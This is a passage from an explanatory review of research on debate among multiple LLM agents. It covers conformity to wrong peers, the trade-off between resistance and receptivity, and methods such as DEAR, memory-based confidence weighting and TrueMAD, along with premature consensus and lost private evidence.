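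Sometimes a dissenting peer strengthened a model's preference for its own label. This backfiring happened in about 15% of interactions on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on positive or negative tone. Qwen-72B backfired most strongly, but much of its resistance to Llama-70B on sarcasm depended on its context. Llama's influence score on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.76 when the researchers removed Qwen's own earlier response, and to 0.53 when they removed both models' explanations. Removing Llama's own earlier response hardly changed its susceptibility to Qwen. Keeping an agent's own reasoning in its context is therefore an easy precaution, but it won't protect every model.

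These scores come from forced disagreements between compressed versions of the models, and they give rare combinations of labels the same weight as common ones. The second step was never run without a peer, so part of each shift may come from the models reconsidering their answers on their own.

A stated answer may also influence a model when it doesn't come from a peer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tests this by writing "The answer is B" with no source, then attributing the same answer to ordinary people or experts. As the title indicates, most of the conformity remains when the answer has no source, so hiding who wrote a response would not remove most of it.

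### Making agents more stubborn

Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents care about being right by promising a payoff for each correct answer and telling them to maximise it. Subversions did not fall significantly and in many cases rose. Hao and colleagues' instruction to change answers only for a concrete reason reduced subversions, but it also reduced corrections.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) shows that this trade-off is common. The study gave 23 open-weight models scripted messages from peers who all agreed. Resistance is the share of right answers a model keeps when the peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it replaces when the peers are right. With no repair, four wrong peers made models adopt the wrong answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly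 alone, and on 71.0% of such questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

Five prompts that required an immediate answer raised resistance but lowered receptivity. The strongest raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the others to avoid favouring either side, but it still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

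Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each situation arises. If right agents face unanimous wrong peers *w* times and wrong agents face unanimous right peers *r* times, the strongest prompt changes the number of right answers by

$$0.079\,w - 0.153\,r.$$

Stubbornness helps only if *w* is almost twice *r*. Suppose five agents are each independently right with probability 0.8. Then one wrong agent among four right ones is 64 times as likely as one right agent among four wrong ones. Shared misconceptions narrow that gap, but on questions a team usually answers well, stubbornness is likely to prevent more corrections than new errors.

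Instructing the model to work through the problem step by step before answering, with the peers' messages already in its context, improved both resistance and receptivity on some questions. On 20 MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, neither changed detectably. On the hard science questions of GPQA, resistance rose by 4.7 points but receptivity fell by 10.0, perhaps because the models rarely completed a correct derivation. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing the overall pattern, although an independent rater classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. Many debate prompts already ask for reasoning, so adding this instruction may help an ordinary debate less.

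### Re-checking alone before reading peers

*Group Perspective Matters* controls who reads whom, and sometimes has an agent check its work without reading any peers. Its method, DEAR, adds two small trained networks to a team of three agents and leaves the language models unchanged. After each round, it takes four steps:

1. A program measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and averages the two into a score $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1.
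2. It converts the scores into each agent's tendency to consult each peer, $b_{ij} = e_{ij}/S_i$, and a remaining uncertainty, $u_i = N/S_i$, where $S_i = N + \sum_j e_{ij}$. If agent 1's scores with its two peers are 0.9 and 0.6, then $S_1$ = 4.5, the tendencies are 0.20 and 0.13, and the uncertainty is 0.67.
3. The first network uses these numbers to choose which peers, if any, each agent reads.
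4. The second network sets each agent's temperature and a related sampling limit for the next round.

In the published example, the question is how many loops a Feynman diagram contains, given a size estimate with a factor of 1/(4π)⁶. Agent 1 correctly answers three, and the other two answer six because they take the exponent to be the number of loops. In the next round, agent 1 receives no peer responses and re-derives its answer from the rule that each loop contributes 1/(4π)². Agent 3 receives both peers' responses, finds the same rule and corrects its answer. Agent 2 keeps its wrong answer for that round, then switches to three after receiving the other two derivations.

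The table compares ordinary debate with DEAR for Qwen3-8B. It counts only agents outside the majority.

| Test | Right agent adopts the wrong majority answer | Wrong agent adopts the right majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% |

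DEAR therefore reduced harmful changes without suppressing useful ones. Some of the rates must be based on few cases, since an opening vote was already right on 93% of the 400 GSM8K questions. It is also unclear how the networks achieve this, because similarity scores are much the same whether a lone dissenting answer is right or wrong. The improvement may come from the independent re-checking or the sampling settings.

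DEAR also outperformed a vote over 16 samples, averaging 72.3% against 66.6% on four mathematics tests and 73.7% against 66.9% on four question-answering tests. Voting used about twice as many tokens as DEAR on mathematics and one and a half times as many on question answering. These counts exclude DEAR's training, which took about four hours per subject area and required questions with known answers. A version in which agents never read their peers' responses, the closest thing to a reflection control, was less accurate than full DEAR, which suggests that the exchange helped.

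### Early agreement on a shared error

When most agents start with the same mistake, they soon cite one another's agreement as support, and later objections have little effect. The unanimous error rate reveals this failure, and Batra and colleagues showed that it can rise even while the vote becomes more accurate. Tracking how many wrong first-round majorities persist to the last round is also useful.

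*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and a wrong framing of the question persisted across rounds in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. These differences are probably too large, because the labels for failed debates drew on summaries of what had gone wrong, while the labels for successful debates came from a process without access to the outcome.

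Across six tests, the opening majority was wrong and stayed wrong in 40.6% of all debates, and it changed from wrong to right in 20.7%. About two-thirds of the wrong majorities therefore stayed wrong. Consensus errors became more common in the first revision round, when agents first read one another's responses. Pitre and colleagues trained a model to predict premature consensus one round ahead from changes in answers and confidence. Its predictions were correct for 66% of debates, compared with 56% for never giving a warning. They did not test whether acting on the warnings improves answers.

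*Remember and Reweight* tries to make agents less likely to stick with a wrong majority answer by giving them a record of past debates. The record contains each question, the agents' responses, how far they agreed and whether they were right. Before a revision round, the program retrieves debates that were in a similar state. If the agents disagree, it favours relevant debates that ended well. The more they agree, the more it favours varied debates, which may include some in which a confident majority was wrong.

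The program then estimates how reliable each peer is. If $s_k$ is the similarity between peer *j*'s current response and its response in past case *k*, and $\zeta_k$ is 1 if that past response was right and 0 otherwise, the peer's confidence score is

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_k s_k\, \zeta_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

If the similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the responses were right in the first two cases, the score is (0.9 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.75. The program marks responses above 0.55 as high confidence and those below 0.45 as low confidence. This score comes from a track record, whereas Zhu and colleagues' agents state their own confidence.

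The table gives average accuracy on four tests for three agents.

| Model | Vote with a matched sampling budget | Plain debate | Debate with memory and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% |

The method scores highest with every model, 0.9 to 2.1 points above the next best column. For Qwen3-8B, dropping the retrieved cases and keeping only the confidence marks gave 78.2%, so the retrieved cases did not help that model.

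The marks seem to make Qwen2.5-7B more selective on questions where the opening majority is wrong. Adding them to memory lowered the subversion rate on these questions from 28% to 21% and raised the correction rate from 11% to 14%, averaged over the four tests. However, subversions rose slightly on economics and corrections fell slightly on engineering. The main comparisons include no reflection control. The method also needs past questions with a signal of whether each answer was right, and a record full of unnoticed mistakes could strengthen the wrong majority.

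### Replies that ignore the argument

Agents can also exchange several rounds of text without discussing anything. Each writes that it has considered the other solutions, then repeats its own answer or adopts the most common one. This can't be detected by counting changed answers, so someone has to read the replies and judge whether they address a specific claim.

Bao and colleagues require agents to engage with their peers by adding a step called TrueMAD before each revision:

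1. All agents share their latest responses, as in ordinary debate.
2. Each agent writes separate advice to every peer, based on its own response and that peer's. It can support a step, point out an error, refine the argument or ask a question.
3. Each agent receives the advice addressed to it along with everyone's responses, and revises. It is free to reject the advice.

The experiment used four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B over four revision rounds. In one control, agents received general notes on the group's responses, and in the other, they received critiques they had written of their own responses. Both controls used as many extra calls as TrueMAD. The table shows mean individual accuracy on 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and on two other tests.

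| Method | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| General notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Self-critique | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Advice from peers | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

Advice from peers gave the best results on every test, and it also raised accuracy when each agent used a different problem-solving method. But it beat the better control by only about two points, on small test sets with separately generated opening answers.

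Another language model rated how precisely replies rebutted a particular argument, on a scale from 1 to 10. TrueMAD raised the average rating from 3.2 to 3.8 on AIME and from 3.8 to 5.4 on TruthfulQA. Simply telling agents to evaluate their peers' answers raised it to 3.4 on AIME and 5.0 on TruthfulQA but left accuracy almost unchanged, so more precise rebuttals don't guarantee better answers.

TrueMAD appears to help agents move to right answers rather than make them stubborn. On AIME, the correction rate divided by the subversion rate rose from 0.85 to 1.96. When only one of the four agents was right, the number of right agents grew in the next round 55% of the time, up from 25%. Accuracy on questions with a wrong opening majority roughly doubled on all three tests, though only to 15–17%. Accuracy on questions with a right majority changed by less than two points.

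It is still unknown whether the advice helps enough to justify the extra computation. TrueMAD takes 68 calls per question, and Bao and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over 68 samples. Their self-critique control also doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because its agents still read their peers' responses.

### Facts that only one agent had

In the last failure, one agent mentions a decisive fact in round 0, its peers agree on an answer that ignores it, and the fact has disappeared by the last round. This is easy to miss because every response can look reasonable given what the agent knew when writing it. To measure it, a researcher can give each agent a different piece of evidence, count how many pieces appear in the other agents' later responses, and compare the debate with a single model call given all the evidence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with private evidence,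 debate did far worse than the single call.

Pitre and colleagues found a similar loss in debates where agents reached consensus prematurely. The agents went on to ignore the result of a search or calculation in 11.6% of these debates, 2.8 times the rate in comparable debates without premature consensus. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven left the overall failure rate about the same, and teams overlooked correct minority answers more often.

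Letting agents retrieve documents had a much larger effect, reducing the failure rate on questions that combine facts from several sources from 74.6% to 36.4%. Retrieval gives agents evidence directly, so this gain does not show that they became better at passing it to each other. The experiments with DEAR, TrueMAD and debate memory don't show that either, because their agents all start with the same question and no private evidence. If all the evidence fits in one context window, giving it to every agent before round 0 is simpler than relying on the debate to spread it.
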